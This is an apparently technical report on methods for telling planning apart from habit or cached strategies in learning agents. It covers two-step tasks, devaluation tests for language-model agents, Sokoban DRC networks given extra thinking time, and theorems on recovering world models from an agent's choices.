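Akam and colleagues simulated several learners on a modified task with a clearer difference between good and bad choices. The common transition had a probability of 0.8. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these reward probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planning helped in this version, earning a reward on 64.9% of trials compared with 59.4% for the model-free learner. But the modification also made the standard analysis misleading, because the purely model-free learner now showed a transition–outcome interaction.

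The interaction arose from the learner's preferences before each trial. When a learner strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the correct one. Correct choices produce more rewards after common transitions and more failures after rare ones, so trials with either outcome tend to begin with a strong preference, which a single result won't overturn. The learner therefore repeats its choice more often after these trials, even though it ignores the transition. Akam and colleagues added a term to their regression for the tendency to repeat correct choices, which removed the interaction for the model-free learner but not for the planner. Wang and colleagues applied the conventional analysis to a task that also had a strong contrast between good and bad choices, so this effect may have contributed to their result.

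A different problem remains after this correction. Akam and colleagues describe a strategy that treats the last trial's result as a cue for the next choice:

- reward in A: choose left
- no reward in A: choose right
- reward in B: choose right
- no reward in B: choose left

These four entries give the same next choice as the model-based learner in every row of the earlier table. But they form a fixed stimulus-response policy, which a learner can acquire through model-free learning with enough practice. Looking at the effect of earlier trials distinguishes this policy from planning, because the policy's choices depend only on the latest trial, while a planner's values also reflect earlier ones.

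A more complex strategy also passes that check. It estimates which of the two states is currently the good one and follows a fixed rule for each case. If it starts by treating both states as equally likely to be good in the modified task, a reward in B raises its estimated probability that B is the good state to 0.8. Because the strategy combines evidence from many trials, its choices look very much like a planner's, and it earns about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to 100,000 simulated trials, but they warn that real datasets are much smaller and that real subjects may not match either model exactly.

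As a remedy, they suggest reversing the transition probabilities from time to time. Suppose left now leads to B with probability 0.7. After a reward in B, the four-entry rule still chooses right, which now usually leads to A. A planner that has learned about the reversal chooses left, because it values left at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 and right at 0.575.

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, used such reversals with 17 mice over some 230,000 trials. These mice behaved radically differently from mice on a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that the fixed version had allowed a different strategy. Reversals also change how a planner should behave, because it has to keep learning the transitions. A common transition confirms that the action leads where the planner expected,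 which gives it a reason to repeat the choice and makes the interaction smaller. The mice did tend to repeat choices after common transitions, while the interaction on the previous trial had no detectable effect. An analyst who looked only for the interaction might have classed them as model-free, although the best-fitting model combined model-based and model-free control.

Reversal tests are less decisive for an AI system that was trained on many reversals. The system could solve the task with a fixed rule that depends on the right combination of where the rewards came from and which actions led where. That is a lot for a mouse to learn, but a network may have millions of episodes to learn it. A better test for a network is a kind of change that was absent from its training. Success is then stronger evidence of planning, but failure is less informative because even a network that plans may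 never have learned that such a thing can change.

### Language models and changing tools

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) mention in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 showed signs of model-based planning in a text-based choice task. In 2024 Coda-Forno and colleagues included the two-step task in CogBench, a set of ten behavioural measures from seven psychology experiments. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced the ones they tested.

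Stay probabilities for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) ran the two-step task on two commercial models and seven small open models, most of which decide without written reasoning. Their average rewards ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, where random choice earns 0.50. Reward is the paper's main score for this task, but it barely differs between planners and model-free learners, so we can't tell from these figures how any of the models chose.

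*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested how four language models responded when the rules changed during a task. It gave the models several groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling tasks and changed, without warning, which group worked. Each run then split into branches in which an earlier group began working again, a new group took over, or nothing changed. The score was the product of the shares of tool calls that went to the working group in the periods after each change point.

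Interpreting the scores after a change requires comparing them with the unchanged branch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.82 when nothing changed and 0.41 or 0.38 when the working group changed, so the change clearly caused difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 even when nothing changed, because it habitually called several groups at once, so its 0.27 after a return to an earlier group is not evidence that it failed to adapt. It completed nearly every task in both branches.

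Ye also instructed the models to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the two weaker models improved only a little. The instruction is a simple reaction rule that requires no prediction, so even very successful quick adaptation is poor evidence of planning when a system continues to receive feedback.

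### A devaluation test for language-model agents

In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber proposed a devaluation test that removes this feedback, but they haven't run it yet. They designed it to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people, but the same explanations apply to any agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome. The agent may have a poor record of which response earns which outcome, or it may have a good record but too strong a link from cue to response.

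An agent would first learn, through rewards, to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. The test itself would provide no feedback. Schulz and Scheuber derive these predictions for an agent that keeps responding:

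| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Keeps responding after both | Poor | Still keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Keeps responding only after long training | Intact | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

They rely mainly on the last column, for two reasons. Devaluation tasks are simple enough that an agent can solve them in many ways, so its behaviour doesn't narrow down the explanation much. A language model's training text also describes people who keep up a habit after long practice, so the model might reproduce that pattern merely by continuing the text in a likely way. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would ask language models from other developers to predict the results in advance, and would test an untrained copy of the agent given only a description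 of the training. Silencing needs neither check because it changes the network but not its input, so the input text can't explain any difference.

This argument is convincing, but it makes the test much harder. The experimenter first has to find separate components for habit and for goal-directed choice, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that some agents may not have them. The middle column is useful even without an intervention. An agent that plans with a wrong record of outcomes will fail a devaluation test, just as the searching system with an outdated map walked into the wall. A failure is therefore little evidence against planning until the experimenter has checked the agent's record.

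### Cached predictions of future states

A system can also pass a devaluation test by caching predictions of future states, as the successor representation does. On the small grid, it adapted immediately when the reward moved but not when a wall was added. It stores long-run totals, which, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, no longer contain the individual transitions.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that separates changes in reward from changes in transition. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a reward. Suppose 1 → 3 → 5 leads to a reward of 10 and 2 → 4 → 6 leads to a reward of 1. The participants then see new sequences that begin at 3 and 4, without returning to 1 or 2. In the reward condition, the rewards swap, so 3 → 5 leads to 1 and 4 → 6 leads to 10. In the transition condition, the third stimuli swap, so 3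 → 6 leads to 1 and 4 → 5 leads to 10. Finally, the participants choose whether to start at 1 or 2. In both conditions, the better choice has changed from 1 to 2.

A model-free learner still prefers 1 in both conditions, because it has had no new experience of starting there. A learner with cached predictions has stored that 1 leads to 5 and 2 leads to 6. In the reward condition, it looks up the new rewards and correctly chooses 2. In the transition condition, 5 is still worth 10 and the learner still predicts that 1 leads to 5, so it wrongly chooses 1. A planner that has learned about the new sequences chooses correctly in both conditions.

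*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows the same contrast in simulated mazes. An agent with cached predictions first explores at random. If the experimenter then places it at a newly rewarded spot a few times, it can take the shortest path there from the maze's starting point on its first attempt. If the experimenter instead places it beside a new barrier, it learns that this one step no longer works, but it still heads for the barrier from the starting point. It failed this second test with every choice of parameters.

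A variant stores single transitions and recomputes its predictions before every choice. It takes the detour correctly, but it still assumes that it will act as it has in the past. After it had learned to walk to one reward, the researchers put a larger reward in a part of the maze that its usual route avoided, and let it find this reward from nearby. From the start, it continued to walk to the smaller one. The three changes together can therefore separate four kinds of learner:

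| Kind of learner | New reward value | Blocked route | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cached state predictions | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Predictions recomputed for the old policy | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Planning with an up-to-date model | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table assumes no further learning between the change and the test. Some learners store past experience and replay it between actions. With enough replay, a learner that relies on stored action values can update them without facing the choice again, and will then pass all three tests even though it does not plan when it chooses.

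### A short protocol

For a system that has learned to choose between two routes or two tools with different outcomes, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. List the plausible alternatives to planning, and work out what each would choose first after the change. If one of them would make the same choice as a planner, add a change on which the two differ.
2. Change the worth of one outcome. In separate runs from the same starting point, change which action leads to which outcome, and add a better outcome off the usual route. Where possible, use kinds of change that the system did not meet in training.
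3. Let the system learn about the change without practising the choice under test. Check that it has registered the change, for instance by asking a language model what each action now leads to.
4. Freeze the weights and stop any replay before the test. Keep the wording, the order of the options and the computing time the same, since extra computing time is a test of its own. Keep the method of reading out the choice the same too. When Hou changed it on a card-sorting task with shifting rules, a different model came out on top.
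5. Score the first choice after the change, and give no feedback during the test.
6. Put an identical copy through the same procedure without the change, and include an action whose outcome stays the same. It is also worth making a change that leaves the task equally hard, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does with grid layouts. If performance drops there too, unfamiliarity may explain the failure.

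## Giving the system more computing time and unfamiliar problems

A planner does part of its work after it sees the problem, and that work takes time. Suppose the searching system on the small grid could extend its list of reachable squares by only two steps per turn. It would need three turns to find the six-step route from B1 round the wall, and if it had to move after one turn, it would be guessing. Extra time would not help a system that uses the table of arrows, because it finds its move in a single lookup. A planner should also handle familiar parts in new combinations, because it works out an answer for each layout, whereas a system that relies on learned answers should fail when it has none for the layout. An investigator can test both predictions without changing a reward or a rule.

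### Sokoban and the DRC network

Most of this work uses Sokoban because a wrong move in that game can make a level unsolvable. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there. The standard levels have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban that they call a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers has a memory laid out like the board. The layer updates the memory at each square from that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. DRC(D, N) stacks D layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. With N = 3, the memory after move t is

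s<sub>t</sub> = f(f(f(s<sub>t−1</sub>, i<sub>t</sub>), i<sub>t</sub>), i<sub>t</sub>)

where f is one run through the stack and i<sub>t</sub> is the encoded picture of the board. DRC(3,3) therefore makes nine layer updates in a row per move, and the memory carries over to the next move. Training was model-free, with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed from one, and a small penalty per step.

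### Three behavioural signs

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and decided to measure three properties that an effective planner should have: learning from little data, generalising to new situations and making good use of extra time. These properties are a looser standard than the three conditions for planning.

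The DRC learned much faster than the alternatives and performed better at the end of training. The table gives the share of unseen Sokoban levels that each network solved after 20 million and after 1 billion training steps.

| Network | Design | After 20 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Repeated layers with a grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep, no memory | 14% | 96% |
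| CNN | Shallower, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Repeated layers, memory not laid out as a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a tree search | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like a standard planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

Fast learning is a poor sign of planning. The three networks designed around planning or simulation were among the weakest here. But on a simple navigation task, VIN solved 80% of mazes after a million steps, while the DRC solved only 30%. Learning speed seems to depend mainly on how well a network's design suits the task. The LSTM, for example, also repeats its layers but lacks the grid layout, and it did badly.

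The generalisation results are stronger. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. They also trained networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. Performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1), compared with 34% in an earlier report on I2A.

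To test whether the trained networks could use extra time, researchers made them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the picture of the board stayed the same. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a simple LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. Levels that needed more extra steps also tended to have longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the six extra steps, its usual mistake without them was to put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

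### Pausing before acting

The same network also takes extra time without being made to. On some levels it walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which started within the first five steps.

They ran several experiments to check whether these cycles were aimless wandering. Making the network stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with an equal number of steps standing still, the network then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' own summary, adds that 82% of cycles disappear if the network is made to stand still for as many steps as the cycle lasts. They also retrained the network with an option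 to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

This is good evidence that the network uses the time and that training rewarded it for doing so. However, training would reward pausing for any computation that solved more levels, so the pauses don't show what the network computes. The pause itself could be a simple reaction to boards that look difficult.

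Newer systems have an explicit way to vary their computing time. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains a controller that either reacts at once or chooses how many time steps to spend planning while the world keeps changing. *Looped Actor* (2026) lets a network repeat a block of layers more or fewer times depending on the current state. Designers supplied the planner in the first kind of system, so it is a useful comparison for a network whose pauses have an unknown purpose.

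### Extra planning or deeper features

A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* objected that the network might use the extra steps to extract more complex features of the present board, as a deeper network would, without considering future moves. Bush and colleagues similarly ask whether the DRC's behaviour comes from planning or from complex learned heuristics.

Time and depth are partly interchangeable. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and runs them once per move. On medium levels, the deeper network learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94%, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained Sokoban networks with and without a memory that carries over between moves, giving both kinds about the same computation per move. At the smallest budget, networks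 with memory did best with four layers, while those without it did best with eight and still scored much lower.

More computation also improves performance on tasks other than puzzles. Anokhin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in predicting the next word of web text, where a two-layer network with carried memory did about as well as a sixteen-layer network without it. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on over 30 tasks, policies with repeated layers improve significantly when those layers are repeated more times. Improvement with extra computing time is therefore weak evidence of planning on its own.

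The pattern of the gain is more informative:

- **Length of the solution.** If the network builds a route piece by piece, longer routes should need more extra steps. This holds for DRC(3,3) but not for DRC(1,1), which also benefits from extra time but doesn't solve longer levels as the time increases.
- **Distance without choices.** Information spreads through a DRC layer mostly from square to square, so a long level may need extra time just to relate distant squares. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* suggested lengthening a corridor, which adds steps but no decisions. If the extra time needed grows as much in a plain corridor as in a level with many choices, the network may only be passing information along.
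- **Number of dependent choices.** Two levels can have solutions of equal length while only one requires the boxes to go in a particular order. A planner that checks consequences should need more time on that one. A feature detector might too, if the order is hard to recognise, so this comparison works best with arrangements that were absent from training.
- **Content of the intermediate states.** If the extra steps build a plan, the activations should represent future moves, and changing them should change what the network later does.

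The number of extra steps a level needs doesn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. This suggests that the network doesn't search as A* does, but it could still be planning in another way.

The last item in the list comes closest to settling the matter, because a deep network can also plan. "Deeper features" rival planning as an explanation only if they don't represent future moves and their consequences. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced weights in DRC(3,3) that extend a path one square at a time. This favours planning over a general gain in depth.

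### Foraging in an open world

Extra time is harder to give in a world that doesn't wait. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid of which the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food comes from cows, which gather in patches and run out for a time as the agent eats them. At each step the reward is

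0.1 × (1 + the number of needs above 5 − the number below 5)

where the four needs are health, food, drink and energy. An agent with all four above 5 earns 0.5, and one with all four below 5 loses 0.3. Each episode takes place in a new arena, and the weights stay frozen during testing.

The agent was a standard recurrent network of 512 units with model-free training. In most experiments, it also had to predict its own position relative to where it started. In a new arena, it first walked in widening loops around its starting point and later moved directly between food patches it had already found. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 of these return visits by five agents. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops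 and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's past or future position from its current activations. The decoder predicted future positions better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They call this implicit planning because the network carries information about where it will go, and its choices between remembered places depend on several factors, even though its training was model-free.

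As this report uses the terms, this is evidence that the agent has information look-ahead could use, but not that it plans. An agent that returns to the last good patch out of habit would also have a predictable position 50 steps later. The study didn't alter the predicted position to see whether the agent would walk somewhere else. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding moment by moment from memory, or following a simple heuristic.

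Without the position-prediction task, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. Agents also foraged worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so foraging well in a small arena doesn't require the information that the decoder reads. Training the network to track its position may have produced much of the structure that looks like a plan.

### Two ways to misread the tests

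A system can look ahead without benefiting from extra time. A network with a fixed number of layers and no memory computes the same output each time it sees the same board, so extra time can't help it. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, which is such a network, solved 59.4% of medium levels, and a probe could decode long-range plans from a single pass. The chess networks that choose a move in one pass have the same limitation. The extra-time test is meaningless for these systems unless someone changes their design so that they can carry work forward from one pass to the next.

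Even a system known to plan may gain little from more computing time. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested MuZero's search without guidance from its learned policy. In the games Lunar Lander and Breakout, searching with MuZero's own learned model failed completely, because more search helps little when the model's predictions are wrong. Wrong predictions can also make a planner fail on new problems, and *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) notes earlier evidence that MuZero doesn't always generalise perfectly on its own.

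The opposite mistake is to infer planning from success on unfamiliar problems. The earlier rule for stepping round a blocked square works on grids of any size, as long as the obstacles are simple. A network that applies the same weights at every square can also reuse a local trick anywhere on a board. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) and wiped its memory after every move, so it had only one layer update to choose each action. It still solved about 95% of the easy Sokoban levels. Such a shallow network has little room to build a long plan, so a high score on those levels is weak evidence that a larger network plans.

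The way a system fails is sometimes more informative than its score. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted DRC(3,3) to larger boards and tested it on zig-zag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15 by 15 squares and none that were larger, however much extra computing time it had. A planner that could extend its route indefinitely would have kept improving with more time, so whatever this network does has a limited range.

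### Choosing problems and controls

A good way to choose problems is to run any system that needs little compute and is unlikely to plan, then keep only the problems it fails to solve. Guez and colleagues built their medium set this way, from levels that the shallow network failed to solve in ten attempts. The remaining problems should allow early mistakes that can't be undone, since otherwise a system can act first and correct itself later. They also need to leave room for improvement. DRC(3,3) already solves 99% of the unfiltered levels, so extra time could hardly help on those.

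The generalisation test should combine familiar parts in new ways. It is better to vary the board size, the number of boxes and the number of dependent choices separately. If the board doubles in size and also has more boxes, either change could cause a failure.

The amount of extra time and the stage of training also affect the result. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit from extra time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, the benefit held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned when to take extra time on its own. Testing several amounts of extra time at several stages of training avoids generalizing from a single measurement.

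Each of the following controls addresses a specific alternative explanation:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Show a different level during the extra steps, then the real one | Whether the memory just needs time to settle, whatever the problem |
| Lengthen a corridor without adding choices | Whether the time goes on passing information across the board |
| Train a matching network without carried memory, as Anokhin and colleagues did | Whether the problems benefit from computation spread over several moves |
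| Give extra steps on a task that needs no planning | Whether more computation helps this network at everything |
| Run a known planner with its search on and off | Whether planning helps on these problems at all |

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) provides a precedent for the last control. It describes versions of MuZero that use search only for learning, only for choosing actions during training, or throughout. If a known planner scores the same with its search switched off, the problems are too easy or the planner's model is too poor, and an unknown system's score on those problems can't be evidence of planning.

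## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent can't plan without some way of predicting what its actions lead to, so evidence of a world model is evidence of one ingredient of planning. The devaluation and detour tests look for a world model by changing the world and watching how the agent responds. Another method keeps the world the same and offers the agent a series of choices between goals. The investigator uses these choices to work out how likely each action is to have each result. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for any agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals, whatever its design or training.

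### What the theorem assumes

The environment has to meet four conditions:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent sees the complete state.
- The rules are fixed. The probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and it doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent's policy takes a goal as part of its input and always makes the same choice when given the same input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach B3 at some point, then be on B4 one step later", or several such sequences joined by "or". The agent may fall short of the best possible policy by a failure rate δ, which means that its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is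 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The table of arrows for the small grid is not an agent of this kind, because it serves only one goal.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the floor at B3 of the open grid is icy, so that moving right from there reaches B4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An investigator could find this number from the agent's choices as follows:

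1. Choose a number of attempts, say 25, and a threshold k.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal. Under the first option, it begins by moving right, and then in 25 attempts at moving right from B3 it must reach B4 at most k times. Under the second option, it begins by moving left, and then in 25 such attempts it must reach B4 more than k times.
3. Record only the first move, which commits the agent to one of the options.
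4. Start with k = 0 and raise it by one at a time until the first move flips from left to right. Call this threshold k\*.
5. Divide k\* by the number of attempts to estimate P.

After the first move, the agent does the same thing under both options. It keeps returning to B3 and moving right, and it has no influence over how often it slips. The first move is therefore a bet on the number of successes, and a good agent bets on the likelier result:

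| Threshold k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.81 | left |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.68 | left |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.51 | left |
| 18 | 0.66 | 0.34 | right |
| 19 | 0.81 | 0.19 | right |

A perfect agent flips at 18, which gives an estimate of 18/25, or 0.72. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 might flip at 17, because 0.49 is more than 90% of 0.51, and the estimate would be 0.68. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result recovers all the rules of the environment.

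### How large the error can be

The theorem guarantees that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of subgoals. Each attempt uses two (move right from B3, then land on the required square), and the first move adds one more, so 25 attempts give n = 51. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/(50 × 0.9)), or about 0.097. With n = 501, it is √(0.42/(500 × 0.9)), or about 0.031. The bound is loose, since the error in the example with 25 attempts could not exceed 0.02.

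Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for the icy square, an agent with δ = 0.1 must handle goals of about 48 subgoals. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, must handle goals of about 420 subgoals. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails at long goals must have learned an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays within the limit set by δ.

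The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.01, the error bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability, so a competent agent may have learned nothing about that accident.

### Agents that break the assumptions

A real agent is likely to do well on some goals and fail completely on others, in which case δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The researchers used a simpler procedure in which the agent bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, an agent that knows P = 0.7 would bet on two failures in a row rather than ten successes, but on ten successes rather than three failures.

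Every agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, with goals up to depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Extending the goals to depth 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes.

However, these agents were model-based, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a world model from agents designed to have one. Finding a world model in an agent trained without that design would be more interesting.

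Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, did find one there. They studied agents that learn a value Q(s, a, g) for each state, action and goal. This is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes the action and then follows its policy. When the values are accurate, they satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, r is the reward for arriving there, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is the discount. Ordinary training adjusts Q until it fits the world's actual transitions. Letcher and colleagues instead hold Q fixed and adjust a candidate P until it fits Q.

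One goal may not be enough to show where the agent's model says a move leads. On the open grid with the goal at B5, squares A3 and C3 are both three steps away, so moving up from B3 would have the same value whether it led to A3 or C3. Adding a second goal at A5 distinguishes the two, because A3 is two steps from it and C3 is four.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm with two joints learned to move its fingertip to four positions. Its learned values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal on goals the arm had never trained on, including one about how fast its joints turn. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The method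 requires the agent's values as well as its choices, so it doesn't suit a system that an investigator can only observe from outside.

### Agents that care only about the next step

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about an agent that is guaranteed to be optimal only for goals it must meet immediately after its first action. Its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, so any transition could still have any probability from 0 to 1. For the proof, they imagine a world in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so whatever the agent does is compatible with any probabilities. The betting procedure doesn't work for this agent because it needs one move to place the bet and later moves to settle it.

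A failure to recover a model is therefore poor evidence that the agent lacks one. An agent that looks one step ahead might predict the result of each action exactly and choose the best, but its choices would never reveal the numbers in its predictions. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent with a good model may plan badly with it and so fail too often for the theorem to apply.

The procedure can also reveal an agent's mistaken beliefs. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, even if it differs from the true rules. Using them on the searching system with an outdated map would show that the map lacked a wall.

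### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues argue from their theorem that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, since training an agent to handle long and varied tasks will make it learn a model anyway. They suggest this may explain why systems develop abilities nobody trained them for, because a model learned for some tasks can serve others. They also hope engineers will extract these models to check an agent's plans for safety. The conference proceedings list the work under a stronger title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" is more accurate than "need", because the theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model but, as they acknowledge, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

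The icy square shows how wide this gap is. At 25 attempts, the investigator asks at most 26 questions, one for each threshold from 0 to 25. An agent could store the answers in a table of 18 "left" entries followed by 8 "right" entries, and follow a fixed routine for returning to B3 and moving right. It would act optimally for all these goals, and the investigator would recover an estimate of 0.72. Yet the table doesn't contain the number 0.7. The agent never predicts anything, and it would keep giving the same answers if the ice melted.

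The example works because the proof uses only about n goals for each transition, few enough to memorise, even though the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n. An agent that handled the full range of goals would need something more compact than a table, and a world model combined with planning is an obvious candidate. The theorem therefore supports planning more strongly when an investigator can show that the agent succeeds on a wide range of new goals, but most of the evidence for planning then comes from that breadth of success rather than from the theorem.

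Even then, the compact method is not necessarily planning. In the robot arm example, the values learned in training contained enough information to plan for joint speeds, but the agent had no means of using it for such a goal. The researchers did that planning with the recovered model. Nothing in the agent's design runs predictions forward when it chooses, although its network might still do something similar internally.

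Asking more questions of the same kind can't show whether the agent uses its model, because a planner and a lookup table can give the same answers to all of them. To find out, an investigator has to alter the model inside the network. This is possible for Sokoban, where researchers have located the transition rules.

### Uneven ability and hidden states

The main published criticism concerns the failure rate. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any limit below 1, an agent that has no memory and is less than optimal will exceed that failure rate on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore certifies one transition at a time rather than the whole environment, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the icy square, with 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, its bound is 0.050, about half the original, but 0.026 of that comes from the failure rate and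 doesn't shrink with more attempts. The certificate also takes the true probability as an input, so it checks an agent's knowledge against a world that the investigator already understands.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two options by coin toss would always do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.097 for the icy square with 25 attempts.

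Cifuentes shows that the theorem still holds in partly hidden worlds, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make its 25 attempts at B3 without knowing it. As long as its first move is right, it is as likely to win the bet as an agent that can see the state. This seriously weakens the recovered model as evidence of planning, because the agent only has to choose the bet with better odds and needs no skill in finding a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the goals had a time limit. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. When all states look alike, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the probabilities can't be recovered from that policy.

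Other papers study what an agent must remember when it can't see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over tasks and proves that strong performance in partly observed worlds requires a memory that supports prediction. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. If two environments call for different actions at the same point, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them there. This difference alone doesn't give the transition probabilities, since the agent might remember "this is the icy one" and apply a stored response. Yamin and colleagues can recover the local transition probabilities only by assuming that the memory also contains enough information to value a set of one-step test goals.

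### Applying the result to language models

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate environments such as websites and software terminals, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. But language-model agents work in conditions very different from those the theorem assumes. An agent browsing a shop's website sees a page but not the stock database behind it, the site may change overnight, and once the agent sends an email, it can't return to the state before.

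The number of questions needed is another obstacle. The experimental environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. Halving the range of possible thresholds with each question would take about five questions per combination at 25 attempts, or about 10,000 in all. A realistic text environment has far more states, and nobody has a complete list of them.

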